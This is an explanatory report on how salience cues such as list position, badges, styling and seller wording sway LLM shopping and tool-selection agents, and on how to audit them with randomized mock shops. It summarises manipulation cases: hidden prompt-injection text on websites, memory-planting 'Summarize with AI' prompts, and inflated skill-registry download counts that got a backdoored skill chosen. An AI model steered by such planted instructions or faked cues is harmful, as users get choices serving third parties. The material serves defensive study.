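# Salience cues as an attack surface when language model agents choose among options

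## How a language model agent chooses among options and who sets the cues it sees

A language model agent is software in which a large language model reads information, decides on the next step and acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Much of this work is choosing from a list. An agent that has to buy a stapler picks a listing, and an agent that has to read a calendar may first pick an add-on from a registry. The choice depends partly on facts about each option, such as its price, and partly on presentation cues, such as its place in the list, the label next to it, its formatting and the adjectives in its description. The user controls almost none of these cues. Shops, sellers, tool authors and strangers with editing accounts set them, and some of them earn money when the agent picks their option.

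*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes an assistant, which draws up a shortlist and leaves the choice to the shopper, from an agent, which selects the product and asks the shopper only to approve the purchase. The paper describes Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which fills carts and makes routine purchases, as a move toward delegated buying. Approval is a weak check on the agent's choice, because a user who sees one stapler and a "buy" button cannot tell which others the agent passed over. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a security company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold surge in agent traffic. Because Cheq has a commercial interest in that figure, it is better evidence that traffic is growing than of how much it has grown.

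### From request to click

Suppose a user asks an agent for a good stapler and gives no other requirements. The agent turns the request into a search query. Before the language model compares anything, the shop's ranking system drops most of the catalogue, orders the rest and returns a page of listings. The model receives the results as page code, a screenshot or a data list that the shop supplies to programs. It compares the listings, chooses one and calls a function that adds it to the cart.

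Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that isolates the last steps. Their agent opens the shop, takes a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, and passes it to the model with a prompt to act as a personal shopping assistant and choose what would suit a typical person. The model explains its reasons and adds one product to the cart. The shop has no separate product pages, so the model has only the screenshot to go on, which shows prices, ratings and review counts as well as grid positions and labels such as "Overall Pick" and "Sponsored". In another version, the researchers replaced the screenshot with a ranked list in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Position still swayed the models, so agents that never look at a rendered page are affected too.

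An *option* is one of the things the agent can choose, such as a product, tool, document or seller. An *attribute* is a property of an option that bears on the user's goal, such as price or battery life. A *salience cue* is a feature of an option's presentation that leads the agent to give it more weight, such as position, formatting, tone or a *badge* (a short label attached to the option). An *attack surface*, in computer security, is all the points where an outsider can feed something into a system and change what the system does. The attack surface of an agent that chooses among options includes every salience cue that someone other than the user or the agent's builder can set.

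Economists use "salience" slightly differently. In the model of human shoppers that Guo and colleagues analyze, people give too much weight to whichever attribute, price or quality, stands out. A salience cue can cause a similar distortion by making an option stand out without changing its attributes.

### Informative and empty cues

Attributes and cues can overlap. A shop may give its "Overall Pick" badge to products that buyers rarely return, which makes the badge evidence of something the user cares about. A search engine ranks an option first partly because the option fits the request. An agent that ignored all such cues would lose useful information.

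How much weight an agent should give a cue depends on what the cue adds to the attributes the agent already knows. Let v be an option's value to the user, x its known attributes and c the cue. A cue, such as a badge or rank, is *empty* when E[v | x, c] = E[v | x], meaning that it does not change the best estimate of the option's value, and *informative* when it should change that estimate. Even an informative cue does harm if the agent changes its estimate more than the evidence warrants.

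Rank in a tool registry shows how the two mix. ClawHub is a public registry of skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, model its search ranking as

score = lexical relevance + vector relevance + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads).

Lexical relevance measures how many words the query and the skill share, and vector relevance measures how close they are in meaning. Both depend on the user's request, while the download term measures popularity, which may or may not track quality. If the logarithm is natural, 579 downloads (the average that Saha and colleagues estimated from 3,000 sampled skills) add about 0.51 to the score, and 20,000 downloads add about 0.79. The first few hundred downloads therefore add more to the score than the next nineteen thousand, so an attacker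 could raise a skill's score considerably by faking only a few hundred.

Faking download counts also makes them weaker evidence of quality. Suppose that half the calendar skills in a registry are good, and that 60% of the good ones but only 20% of the bad ones have high download counts. A high count then raises the chance that a skill is good from 50% to 75%. If people who publish bad skills inflate their counts until 60% of those skills look popular as well, a high count leaves the chance at 50%. A high count looks the same in both cases, so its value as evidence depends on who can set it and how hard it is to fake.

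Experiments with badges can be hard to interpret. Allouah and colleagues assigned badges at random, so the badges carried no information about quality in the mock shop, but the models could not have known that. Columbia Business School's account of the work compares the agents with human consumers, who also interpret signals from the platform and sometimes discount advertisements. A model that favors an "Overall Pick" may be applying a rule that serves buyers well in real shops. The rule becomes a weakness once someone can get the badge without the quality it is meant to indicate. A model's preference for one column of a grid over another is harder to justify.

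Cues in the wording of a product description are the hardest to separate from the product's attributes. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) puts a monetary value on how much seller cues sway AI shoppers. Each cue is a single plausible sentence that the researchers stipulate to be true of the product. Such a sentence can describe a real attribute and still mislead. If one seller mentions a steel base and a rival with the same steel base does not, the true statement can lead the agent to compare the two products wrongly. The researchers stress that "plausible" does not mean "verified". A deployed agent would need an independent check on the facts, which their method does not provide.

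### Who can set which cue

On a shop page, the platform orders the results and assigns badges, while the seller supplies the title, pictures and description. The seller can also influence the parts the platform controls, for instance by paying for placement.

A skill registry gives the interested party more room to influence the agent's choice. A skill's author writes its name and description, and agents typically read this metadata first, loading the full instructions only when they need them. Much of the choice therefore depends on the author's own promotional text, and Saha and colleagues found in laboratory trials that rewording the description alone could get a skill chosen. The registry supplies the skill's rank, download count and security scan result.

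In an editable document collection, such as Wikipedia or a Reddit forum, someone who owns none of the options can still promote one or disparage another. The table below gives typical entries for all three settings.

| Salience cue | Who can set it | What that party gains | Could the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Platform, through its ranking; seller or tool author, through advertising, keywords or fake popularity; site owner, by gaming search engines | Platform: advertising income. Others: more selections, or a place on the list at all | Seldom, if the agent shows only its pick |
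| Badge | Platform or registry; seller or tool author, where the badge depends on stock, reviews or downloads they can influence | Platform: sales of the goods it favors. Others: credibility they did not earn | The badge, yes; whether the option deserves it, no |
| Visual emphasis | Seller, in pictures and listing text; app developer; document editor, through bold type and headings | Extra weight for one option or one attribute | Bold type, yes; faint or off-screen text, almost never |
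| Wording | Seller; tool author; document editor; competitor, through reviews, comments and edits | A flattering comparison, or damage to a rival | Visible text reads like ordinary copy; hidden text escapes notice |
| Name or label | Seller; tool author; document editor, through titles | A match with the user's request, or confusion with a trusted brand | Only by looking closely at near-identical names |

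To fill in the table for a particular agent, the builder replaces these general entries with specifics, such as which company runs the ranking, which fields a seller can edit, and which parts of a page reach the model. Some cells will then have fewer entries. For example, an agent that receives only JSON gets no colors or font sizes, although it still gets capital letters and formatting marks inside a description field.

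A user can look at the same screen as the agent and still miss the cue, so the last column needs the most care. In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) placed text in mobile apps in a color only 12 levels from the background, on a scale that normally has 256. Agents that worked from screenshots could read it, but none of the study's 195 participants noticed it spontaneously. This was a laboratory result, but it rules out "the user would have seen it" as a general defense.

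### Documented attempts to influence agents

Sellers and site owners already write for AI systems. It is much less clear how often this changes what a deployed agent chooses, because most reports record the attempt but not its effect.

The best-documented commercial practice is planting a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found about 50 distinct prompts designed to do this from 31 companies, including health, finance and legal businesses. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that open the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it carries the company's endorsement of itself into later conversations. Users could find the text by inspecting the link or the saved memories, but few would think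 to look. Microsoft also found ready-made tools that help website owners do this. It did not measure how many recommendations changed, and it notes that success varied by assistant and over time.

Other site owners put the text on the page itself. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) searched an archive of the public web for known patterns of prompt injection, an attack through text or images that the model reads. It found sites trying to make AI assistants promote their business over others, including one that used an elaborate prompt apparently generated by an automated marketing suite. Google judged most of what it found unsophisticated, though the archive leaves out most social media. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes hidden text that promoted a phishing site posing as a well-known betting platform. Both reports are based on observations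 of live websites. Unit 42 also found a page with hidden text meant to get a scam advertisement past an AI reviewer, but knew of no confirmed case of this working against a deployed reviewer.

Outsiders also manipulate position. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns whose operators raised their sites in search results, so that agents would be more likely to find them, and then hid instructions in the pages. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam.

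Some of the observed practices need no hidden text. Companies publish articles that rank themselves "the best" in their category, and PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* traces public reports of AI answers citing such lists as authoritative back to May 2025. These citations show that the content reached the output, but nobody can say what the answers would have recommended without it. Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reports that the definition of spam in Google's search policy first mentioned AI in May 2026 and now includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google's search engine.

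Sites with user-written content attract the same effort. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking forum say that sellers of peptides and hormone therapy covertly spam the forum, and that they do so to get chatbots to pick up their posts. Paid editing of Wikipedia is an older practice. Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) discusses a communications firm that paid an editor to clean up clients' pages with small edits that readers hardly notice. Nothing suggests that the firm was trying to influence AI, but an agent that consults Wikipedia reads the same edited text.

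Researchers who attacked a live tool registry provide the clearest evidence that an outsider can set a cue there and that an agent can choose by it. In The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot/Moltbot* (both earlier names for OpenClaw), the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly describes calling the registry's download counter in a loop until his deliberately harmless backdoor showed more than 4,000 downloads. Developers in seven countries then installed it. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how its researchers used an unprotected function, which could raise any skill's count without limit, to move their own skill to the top of its category. The skill ran about 3,900 times in six days. When they asked their own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks, it picked theirs and gave the high score as its reason. This was a demonstration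 with one agent, and the registry's developers fixed the flaw within a day of the report in March 2026.

Controlled tests provide effect sizes, which field observations do not. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) highlights an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues on commercial systems, in which manipulated pages raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The researchers controlled the pages, and the commercial systems have changed since. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which just 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could make AI agents output spam fairly consistently. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote seller-controlled sources in 22 ways across 600 laboratory cases. At worst, this raised the rate at which flawed products entered the recommendations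 by 83.2 percentage points.

Averages over several models can hide large differences between them. In a test reported by Manic (2026) in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 shopping runs. Claude Opus never bought it, so the other models' average was above 37%.

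## Measuring position and badge effects with a randomized shop page

To measure how much a badge or a better place on the page sways a particular agent, an auditor has to show it many versions of the same page and vary the cue. Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop that does this, called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). Its code and data are public, so a builder can run the same audit on other models or products. The researchers examined three 2025 models in detail: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

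### Generating the pages

The shop sells eight kinds of product, from toothpaste and staplers to washing machines. For each kind, the researchers took eight real listings from Amazon and generated 500 random scenarios, for a total of 4,000. Each scenario is one page that shows the eight products in two rows of four, and the agent chooses one.

A program shuffles the products on the grid, with every order equally likely, and then assigns badges. Between one and four products get a "Sponsored" badge. One of the others gets "Overall Pick", and one product with neither badge gets a scarcity badge such as "Only 3 remaining".

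The program also changes every product's price, number of reviews and rating. It multiplies the price by a random factor, which lies between 0.74 and 1.35 about two-thirds of the time, and varies the number of reviews more widely. It moves the rating up or down by at most 80% of its distance from five stars, so a product rated 4.5 ends up between 4.1 and 4.9. These changes are large enough to affect the agent's choice while keeping the products realistic.

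### Why random assignment isolates a cue

A *position effect* is the change in an option's chance of selection when only its place in the list or on the page changes. Purchase records from a real shop are poor evidence of this effect, because shops tend to put strong products at the top and give the same products badges. If an agent buys a badged stapler in the top left corner 40% of the time, we cannot tell from the records how much of that is due to the corner, the badge or the stapler itself.

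ACES places each stapler on the page at random. Over 500 pages, each stapler appears in each of the eight cells about 62 times, at varying prices and with varying neighbors. Good and bad staplers appear about equally often in every cell, so if the agent buys more from the top row, the position is the cause. The same reasoning applies to the "Overall Pick" badge, which mediocre products receive as often as good ones.

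This argument applies only to what the program randomizes. Each product kept its own picture, brand and title, so we cannot use these pages to measure the effect of a better picture. The researchers tested rewritten titles in a separate experiment.

No product carries more than one of the three badges, so all the sponsored products fall in the group without "Overall Pick". A simple comparison of products with and without that badge would therefore be slightly unfair. Estimating the three badge effects together solves this. Some data is also missing, as the analysis contains 3,756 choices for Claude Sonnet 4, 3,931 for GPT-4.1 and 3,953 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than 4,000 for each. An auditor who copies the design should check whether missing choices cluster on particular layouts, because that could bias the estimates despite the randomization.

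### The conditional logit model

The researchers analyzed the choices with a *conditional logit*, a standard statistical model of choice among several options that the economist Daniel McFadden set out in 1974. It gives each product on a page a score, which economists call utility:

U = β_pos·x + β_S·S + β_O·O + β_L·L + β_price·ln(price) + β_rating·rating + β_reviews·ln(reviews) + θ + ε

Each β is a coefficient that the analysis estimates from the agent's choices. The other terms are as follows:

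- **x** is the product's position, written as four entries that are each 0 or 1. One entry marks the top row, and the other three mark columns 1, 2 and 3. The bottom row and column 4 serve as the baseline, so all four entries are 0 for the bottom right corner.
- **S, O and L** equal 1 if the product carries the "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or scarcity badge, and 0 otherwise.
- **Price and number of reviews** enter as natural logarithms, so percentage changes are what count. A rise from $10 to $11 has the same effect as a rise from $100 to $110. The rating enters directly, in stars.
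- **θ** is a constant for each product. It absorbs everything about the product that stays the same from page to page, such as its brand and picture.
- **ε** is random noise, which allows the agent to choose differently on pages where the rest of the score is the same.

The model assumes that the agent picks the product with the highest score. Let V be the score without the noise. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing product j is

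P(j) = exp(V_j) / [exp(V_1) + … + exp(V_8)].

A fitting program then searches for the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable. These coefficients summarize the language model's behavior over thousands of pages, but the model does not literally calculate such a score.

Two of the model's simplifications matter for an audit. It adds a row effect to a column effect, which assumes that the top row has the same effect in every column. It also uses one set of coefficients for all eight kinds of product, so a badge that made toothpaste more likely to be chosen and washing machines less likely could appear to have no effect. With enough trials, a builder can estimate a separate coefficient for each cell and fit a separate model for each kind of product.

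### What the three models favored

The table gives the estimates from Allouah and colleagues, with standard errors in parentheses. An estimate less than about two standard errors from zero is hard to distinguish from no effect.

| Term | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (against bottom row) | 1.224 (0.046) | 1.045 (0.046) | 0.344 (0.041) |
| Column 1 (against column 4) | −0.297 (0.065) | 1.122 (0.061) | −0.264 (0.057) |
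| Column 2 (against column 4) | 0.557 (0.058) | 0.019 (0.065) | −0.742 (0.061) |
| Column 3 (against column 4) | 0.416 (0.059) | −0.013 (0.066) | 0.162 (0.054) |
| "Sponsored" | −0.135 (0.068) | −0.248 (0.072) | −0.263 (0.067) |
| "Overall Pick" | 1.060 (0.077) | 0.802 (0.083) | 1.897 (0.072) |
| Scarcity badge | −0.076 (0.094) | −0.105 (0.099) | −0.342 (0.098) |
| ln(price) | −1.623 (0.079) | −1.612 (0.083) | −2.190 (0.080) |
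| Rating, per star | 4.913 (0.218) | 8.300 (0.269) | 5.388 (0.218) |
| ln(number of reviews) | 0.415 (0.023) | 0.739 (0.026) | 0.501 (0.023) |

All three models favored the top row, but they differed sharply by column. The size of these effects is easier to see for eight products that are identical except for position. Without any position effect, each would have a 12.5% chance. The coefficients imply these chances instead:

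| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

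Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the second cell of the top row makes Claude Sonnet 4 about six times as likely to buy it. The top left corner, where a ranked page normally starts, is the best cell for GPT-4.1, but Claude Sonnet 4 buys from it slightly less often than it would if it chose all cells equally. A seller who pays for first place therefore gets very different value from different agents, and a builder cannot assume that the first option has the unfair advantage.

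The "Overall Pick" badge made all three models much more likely to choose a product, especially Gemini 2.5 Flash, and "Sponsored" made them somewhat less likely to. The scarcity badge had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini 2.5 Flash modestly less likely to choose the product. The researchers take the first two results to mean that the models trust the platform's endorsement and are skeptical of advertising, though the experiment shows only that the labels changed the choices.

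### Converting a coefficient into a chance

A coefficient of 1.060 means little to someone who has to approve an agent, but it converts easily into a change in probability. If an option's chance is p, its odds are p/(1 − p). Adding b to the option's score multiplies those odds by exp(b). Solving for the new chance gives

p' = p·exp(b) / (1 − p + p·exp(b)).

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 chooses a stapler 10% of the time and the shop then gives it the "Overall Pick" badge. Here b = 1.060 and exp(b) is about 2.886, so the new chance is (0.1 × 2.886) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 2.886) = 24.3%. The same badge raises a 10% chance to 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and to 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowers a 10% chance to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

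The percentage-point gain from a badge depends on the product's starting chance of being chosen. With Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" raises a 1% chance to 2.8% and a 50% chance to 74.3%. An audit report that states a badge "adds 14 points" should therefore include the starting chance.

The formula also assumes that nothing else on the page changes. In a shop that awards only one "Overall Pick" per page, a product that gains the badge takes it from a rival. Ignoring position, moving the badge to one of eight otherwise identical products raises that product's chance of being chosen by Claude Sonnet 4 from 10.1% to 29.2%.

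Adding coefficients gives the combined effect of cues that appear together. A seller who buys an advertisement may move from the bottom row to the top row and receive the "Sponsored" badge at the same time. For Claude Sonnet 4, b is then 1.224 − 0.135 = 1.089, which raises a 10% chance of being chosen to 24.8%. The same purchase raises it to 19.8% with GPT-4.1 but only 10.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A negative coefficient for "Sponsored" therefore does not show that an agent resists advertising, because the placement can raise the chance of being chosen by far more than the badge lowers it.

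### Converting a coefficient into a price

Cues can also be expressed in money, by asking how much a seller could raise the price after gaining a cue and still sell as often as before. If the seller multiplies the price by λ, the score changes by β_price·ln(λ). Setting β_price·ln(λ) + b = 0 gives λ = exp(−b/β_price). For "Overall Pick" and Claude Sonnet 4, the price increase is

exp(1.060/1.623) − 1 ≈ 0.92, or about 92%.

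A $10 stapler that gains the badge could thus cost about $19.20 and sell as often as before. Allouah and colleagues calculated the same price equivalent for each cue and two attributes. A negative figure is the price cut a seller would need to offset the cue.

| Change to the option | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row to top row | +112.6% | +91.2% | +17.0% |
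| Gains "Overall Pick" | +92.2% | +64.5% | +137.8% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 star | +35.4% | +67.3% | +27.9% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19.4% | +37.4% | +17.2% |
| Gains "Sponsored" | −8.0% | −14.3% | −11.3% |
| Gains scarcity badge | −4.6% | −6.3% | −14.5% |

Each of these figures is a ratio of the cue's effect to the effect of price, so a model whose choices depend little on price will show large price equivalents even if the cue itself is weak. The largest figures also depend on the assumed shape of the price curve. The random price factor exceeds 1.92 in only about 1.5% of draws, so the trials contain few products at nearly double their original price. It is safer to conclude that "Overall Pick" outweighed any ordinary price difference than to quote 92% as a measured markup.

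### The same products as a data list

In the JSON version of the experiment, each product was a record with its title, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a true-or-false field for each badge. The list had no images. Each position got its own coefficient except the eighth and last, which was the baseline.

The position effects differed from those on the page. For eight identical products, Claude Sonnet 4's coefficients imply that it would choose the first about 30% of the time, with the chance falling steadily to 4% for the last. GPT-4.1 would choose the first product 27% of the time and each of the others between 8% and 13%. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third place, at about 22%. Claude Sonnet 4 had slightly disfavored the top left corner of the page's grid, but it strongly favored the top of the list. Measuring position effects on a web page therefore can't replace testing the data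 feed that an agent uses.

The "Overall Pick" badge had an even larger effect than it did on the page. It raised a 10% chance of being chosen to 58.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 55.6% with GPT-4.1 and 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Sponsored" cut a 10% chance to 5.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.8% with GPT-4.1, but its effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash was too small to distinguish from zero. The scarcity badge, which had done little on the page, lowered a 10% chance to between 5% and 7% with all three models.

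The experiment does not establish why the effect of badges grew stronger. A field that reads "true" may be harder to overlook than a small label in a screenshot, and without pictures the model has less to weigh against it. The wording of the request may also have contributed. The paper prints a neutral prompt for these trials, but the slides by Allouah and colleagues, with the same coefficients, show a sample prompt that includes an instruction to consider "any special tags or offers". An audit prompt should omit that instruction unless the deployed agent's prompt contains it.

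The list trials also show how sample size limits an audit. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash was slow, the researchers ran only 100 scenarios per kind of product with it, against 500 for the other two models. Its first-position estimate was 0.394 with a standard error of 0.204, compared with a standard error of 0.090 for GPT-4.1. With a standard error as small as GPT-4.1's, Gemini's estimate would have been clearly different from zero. Halving a standard error takes about four times as many trials.

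### Tests with one right answer

The logit model measures how much a cue changes the agent's choices, but it cannot show that any single choice was wrong, because people reasonably want different staplers. ACES therefore includes simpler tests in which the eight listings are identical except that one is slightly cheaper or has a slightly higher rating. Choosing any of the other seven is a mistake, and an agent that picked at random would make it 87.5% of the time.

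When one listing had a rating 0.1 star higher, the older GPT-4o failed to choose it in 71.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7%, GPT-4.1 in 15.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 did better when one listing had a 1% discount, failing to choose it in 0.5% and 9.3% of trials. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the discounted listing in 63.7%.

The researchers read the explanations the models gave when they failed. In some, the model described all the products as identical. In others, it identified the best one but picked another without giving a reason, or dismissed the low price as a display error. An agent that overlooks a small real difference can choose only by presentation, so these failures give position and badges more influence.

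*Agent Visibility Is Model-Dependent*, an account of a later version of the study on the marketing site Agile Brand Guide, reports that the latest models as of December 2025 almost never failed tests in which one product was plainly cheaper or better rated, but that their choices still depended strongly on position. The randomized audit is therefore still needed for agents that pass every test with one right answer.

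### How a model update reversed a preference

Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the final release of Gemini 2.5 Flash while Allouah and colleagues were working. They had already tested the preview, so they repeated part of the experiment on the final release, shuffling only the positions. The coefficient for the top row went from −0.071 (standard error 0.031) for the preview to 0.586 (0.042) for the final release.

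The preview only slightly preferred the bottom row. With identical products, it would have chosen from the top row 48% of the time, while the final release would have done so 64% of the time. Individual products' shares changed more. The Fitbit Versa watch lost 25.1 percentage points of its category's choices and the Kenmore washing machine lost 25.6, although neither listing had changed.

A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. The researchers ran the full experiment in early August 2025 and again in late September. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed, but the top-row coefficient for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.344 to 0.659. For identical products, that raises the top row's share from 58% to 66%. A builder who records only the model's name could not explain the shift.

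Choices changed further in later model generations. Agile Brand Guide reports that GPT-4.1's most favored position was GPT-5.1's least favored, and that the Fitbit Inspire's share of choices rose from about 45% under Claude Sonnet 4 to 77% under Claude Opus 4.5 but fell from 25% under GPT-4.1 to 6% under GPT-5.1. The directions of the badge effects were more stable. A poster by Allouah and colleagues that features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview again reports that "Sponsored" lowers the chance of selection and that the platform's endorsement raises it.

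### What one page leaves out

The agent in ACES cannot open product pages, scroll, read reviews or go back to compare two candidates, and it has no record of the user's past purchases. The request is also deliberately vague. A more specific one, such as a black stapler under $15, leaves less room for presentation to affect the choice, although telling the models to ignore position did not remove its effect. The researchers excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and turned off optional reasoning in the others because they expected shopping agents to need quick replies.

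In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models that could decide which listings to inspect. The agents were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, and least likely to inspect those in the middle. A test like ACES can't measure this effect because its agent receives all eight products at once. When the agents then chose a product, Wadi and Ma found position effects mainly when the models used less reasoning effort. The ACES coefficients may therefore overstate the effect of position on an agent that reasons at length.

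Position effects also persist in more recent tests of choices among few options. *A Cue's Hidden Price* reports that models picked the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of trials where the seller's cue had little influence. When two identical products had the same price, every model almost always picked the first. The price difference needed to overcome this position effect depended on how sensitive the model was to price. When the products and prices are identical, picking the first costs the user nothing, but it still determines which seller gets the sale.

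The researchers balanced the order of the products so that position would not distort their estimates for other cues. They note that the result is an average over orders and does not describe the cue's strength in any one position. Balancing was not enough when the agents saw the products as images, because position then decided the choice almost completely and the researchers could no longer measure the effect of a visual cue. An auditor who finds no badge effect should therefore check whether the agent chose the same position every time.

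## Testing visual emphasis and wording

ACES varies a product's position, badges and numbers, but not how each listing looks. Sellers and site owners can also change a listing's look and rewrite its text. An auditor can measure the effects of these cues in the same way, but keeping everything else fixed is harder because a livelier description, for example, may also mention a feature that the old one left out.

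### Changing the look of one listing

A web page's HTML contains its words and links, while separate style rules, written in CSS, set the colors, fonts, sizes and layout. An auditor can save a copy of a page and edit only the style rules for one listing. The agent then gets the same words and prices with a different appearance.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, did this with five real pages: laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news articles on NPR. They took the first item on each page as the target and made 48 variants of it, in eight families:

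- **Background color** of the item's card, the box that holds its picture and text
- **Text color**
- **Font family**
- **Font size**
- **Card size**, from 0.8 to 1.5 times the original
- **Clarity**, by blurring or sharpening either the whole card or only its picture
- **Order**, by moving the item to the middle or end of the list
- **Position**, by moving it out of the list into a banner, header or sidebar

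The agent's task was to find the best item on the page. It saw one screen at a time, could scroll up and down, and finished by clicking. The researchers ran each variant 50 times and recorded the target click rate, the share of trials in which the agent clicked inside the target's card. A variant's effect is its target click rate minus that of the original page. They tested three small open models (UI-TARS 7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.1v-9B) and OpenAI's computer-use agent.

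Seven strongly colored backgrounds raised the click rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Cards at 1.2 and 1.5 times the original size raised the click rate by 12% and 20% (apparently percentage points) compared with the shrunken card. Moving the target down the list or blurring its whole card lowered its click rate. Blurring only the picture rarely mattered, and changes to font style and text color had no consistent effect. The researchers infer that the agents relied mainly on the card's text, which stays legible when only the picture is blurred.

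The evidence is stronger for background color than for card size. Six of the seven backgrounds differed from the original at the 5% significance level, as did all three degrees of blur on the whole card, but the two enlarged cards did not (p = 0.12 and 0.08). With 48 variants, two or three would pass this test by chance even if none had any effect.

These averages also hide large differences between agents, as the highest and lowest click rates show:

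| Agent | Original | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 7B | 25.6% | 40.9% (largest font) | 6.0% (sidebar) |
| OpenAI's agent | 36.4% | 49.6% (orange background) | 0.8% (end of list) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.0% | 68.0% (largest card) | 6.0% (slightly blurred picture) |
| GLM-4.1v-9B | 28.0% | 77.0% (green background) | 3.0% (end of list) |

The five most effective variants for UI-TARS all changed the font or its size, and even the slightest blur on a picture eliminated most of Qwen3-VL-8B's clicks. Both results differ from the average across agents, so a builder can't assume that fonts and pictures are harmless for a particular agent. One shade of purple also had opposite effects on two agents, cutting GLM-4.1v-9B's click rate from 28% to 6% and raising that of OpenAI's agent from 36.4% to 44.5%.

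Some of these differences could be noise. With 50 trials per version and a click rate near 30%, two rates for one agent on one page have to differ by about 18 points before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Averaging over five pages lowers that threshold to about 8 points, so the purple background's gain with OpenAI's agent is close to the smallest effect the test could detect.

Yu and colleagues also measured how often an agent's written reasoning mentioned the target, using another language model as the judge. Variants with more clicks generally had more mentions, with some large exceptions. When the target moved to the page header, GLM-4.1v-9B mentioned it in 92% of trials but clicked it in 14%. Clicks are the better measure of choice, because the prompt told agents to start by listing every item on the screen and a mention may show only that the agent followed this instruction.

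The target was always the first item on the original page, where it already had an advantage. An auditor who copies the design should rotate the target, so that the results don't depend on one product in one favorable place. Testing a page where several cards have colored backgrounds would also help. The study changed one card among plain ones, so it measured the effect of standing out, which may shrink once every seller uses the same color.

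### Rewriting a product description

Allouah and colleagues tested wording by having an AI model rewrite one seller's product description in their mock shop. For each of the eight kinds of product, they first ran 200 trials with shuffled positions and recorded every product's share of the choices. They then picked one product at random from those the shopping agent had chosen at least once. A second model, such as GPT-4.1, received a screenshot, the product's features and its competitors' shares, and rewrote the description to appeal to the agent. The researchers told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. They then repeated the same 200 arrangements with the new text, so that a change in positions could not explain a gain.

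The rewritten product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1, with standard errors of 1.3 to 1.4 points. Most rewrites did little, however. Eight kinds of product and three models make 24 pairs, and about 75% of them showed no significant change. The other six showed large gains:

| Model | Significant gains in share (percentage points) |
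|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Toilet paper +15.4, iPhone cover +9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Mousepad +21.8, office lamp +16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | iPhone cover +23.6, toothpaste +9.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4's two gains add up to 24.4 points. An average of 2.69 over eight products comes to only 21.5, so the other six rewrites slightly lowered sales on balance. A seller is more likely to see no visible change, with a small chance of a very large one, than the small, dependable benefit they would expect from the average alone.

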